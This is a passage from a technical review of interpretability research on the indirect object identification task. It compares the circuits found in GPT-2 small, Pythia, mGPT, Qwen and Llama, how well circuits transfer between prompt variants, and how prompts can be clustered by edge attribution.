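For example, if two circuits have 150 links each and share 100, there are 200 different links in total and the distance is 0.5.

The prompts covered both name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into a John-first group and a Mary-first group, and the wording made no clear difference within either group. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more groups, which were small and corresponded to the wording.

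Name mover 9.9 is in the representative circuit for both John-first and Mary-first prompts in GPT-2 small, but the signals it receives at END in the two groups have negative cosine similarity. On the John-first prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that was automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at "to", and 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". On a Mary-first prompt, the signals seem to be broader cues about parallel structure.

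This result agrees well with the findings of the 2024 feature studies, and its method doesn't use their dictionaries. It also supports the role of head 8.6, which one of those studies left out. But the label "second item in a parallel pair" fits both "second name" and "name after 'and'", as the earlier feature labels did.

The descriptions need some caution because language models wrote and judged them. For 63% of the GPT-2 small signals, the description fitted contexts where the signal is strong significantly better than it fitted random ones. The method explains why heads attend where they do, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their groups provide no evidence about its errors.

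In the averaged diagram, an arrow from head 8.6 to head 9.9 can be correct for both name orders even though it represents different information in each. The map of heads can stay the same, but the explanation of what passes between them needs to change.

### Several circuits in one dataset

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ask in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* whether a dataset for one task can contain several mechanisms without anyone noticing. To start with a case where the answer was known, they mixed IOI prompts with prompts from a sequence task, in which GPT-2 small continues a repeated list of names, and searched for a single circuit. Each circuit in the table contains 5% of the model's edges.

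| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequences only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The mixed circuit does as well on each task as that task's own circuit, so comparing scores doesn't show that it combines two circuits, but comparing edges does. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 39% occur only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit, 27% in both and 2% in neither.

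These figures are also evidence about whether a model reuses parts across tasks. Some overlap makes sense, since induction heads continue repeated sequences and also help with IOI. But the sequence circuit does worse on IOI than a model with every edge ablated, so two tasks can share many connections even when the circuit for one doesn't work for the other.

Rai and colleagues then compared variants of IOI. Besides the usual prompts, they used each name order separately, a passive version ("John was given a drink by"), a version with three people, one with an extra sentence about Mary, and one with letters for names ("Person X"). For each variant, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts, tested it on other variants, and compared its score with that of the target variant's own circuit. They counted a transfer as failed if its score fell short by more than the variation expected from sampling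 the test prompts.

Across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tests on 21 pairs of IOI variants checked whether the circuit for one variant also worked on the other. Circuits transferred in both directions for three pairs, in only one direction for 14, and in neither for four. When letters replaced names, transfer failed in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit.

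In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on John-first prompts transfers to Mary-first prompts, but the Mary-first circuit transfers poorly to John-first prompts. The John-first circuit scores 0.55 on Mary-first prompts, close to the Mary-first circuit's 0.59. The Mary-first circuit scores only 0.52 on John-first prompts, where the John-first circuit scores 0.85. Ablating each edge directly, instead of estimating its effect with gradients, gave the same asymmetry. This could mean that the John-first circuit contains everything needed for Mary-first prompts, or that two different mechanisms partly overlap.

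A failed transfer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the circuit found on a prompt variant isn't always the best one for that variant. On a pool of prompts with both name orders, the circuit found on John-first prompts alone scored 0.85, while the circuit found on the whole pool scored 0.73. Transfer scores therefore partly measure how well each circuit search worked. The same comparison shows that averaging over more varied prompts can produce a worse circuit of a given size.

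Rai and colleagues propose a way to separate mechanisms without knowing the variants. Before searching for circuits, they calculate each edge's attribution for every prompt and group prompts with similar attributions, then find a circuit for each group. When they applied this to GPT-2 small using the two name orders and the passive version, most Mary-first prompts fell into one group and most John-first prompts into another, while the passive prompts were spread over all three groups.

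This supports the split that Franco and colleagues found, but it doesn't show how many mechanisms there are. For mixtures within one task, the researchers set the number of groups equal to the number of variants because their automatic rule produced too many groups. For pairs of variants that transferred in at least one direction, the groups were not consistently more structured than random ones. The method seems most useful for suggesting where an averaged circuit might need splitting, which an experiment would then have to confirm.

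### IOI in other models

Wang and colleagues took only a preliminary look at a larger model, GPT-2 medium. The 2026 studies go further, and one of their clearest results is that the attack with a second "Mary" doesn't work everywhere. The prompts with an extra sentence about Mary are of the same kind, and Rai and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Prompts | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
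|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-first | 98.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
| John-first | 99.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 68.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Three people | 60.8% | 98.2% | 100% |

All three models solve the standard task almost perfectly, but only GPT-2 small has trouble when both names occur twice. The two larger models must have some way of ignoring the extra mention, so they can't rely only on a simple signal that a name occurred before. Their circuits may therefore differ from GPT-2 small's in more than the number of heads.

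The effect of name order varies between models too.

| Model | What mainly separates its IOI circuits | Compared by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Name order | Signals between components; edge attributions |
| Pythia-160M | Wording | Signals between components |
| mGPT, a multilingual model | Name order, then language | Signals between components |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Active or passive voice | Edge attributions |
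| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mostly active or passive voice | Edge attributions |

Name order also has a smaller effect on the transfer scores in the larger models. When the Mary-first circuit replaces the John-first circuit on John-first prompts, faithfulness falls by 0.33 in GPT-2 small, 0.14 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen.

Franco and colleagues compared how mGPT handles IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used many of the same components in all four languages, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. Circuits were more alike for more closely related languages. The correlation between circuit distance and syntactic distance was 0.83, though it was calculated from only six pairs of languages. The correlation was similar in Gemma-2 2B (0.80).

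There is less evidence about which kinds of head recur. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models too. The comparisons above don't show whether the larger models have name movers and S-inhibition heads, because Rai and colleagues compared edges and scores, not what each head does. To find out, someone would have to test whether individual heads in Llama or Qwen copy names or steer attention away from the repeated one.

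The evidence that those two models treat both name orders alike has a similar weakness. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 handles both orders but receives different signals for each. If Llama's heads work that way, a method that scores only the connections between components could group the two orders together even though the model treats them differently. Applying ACC++ to Llama would test this directly.
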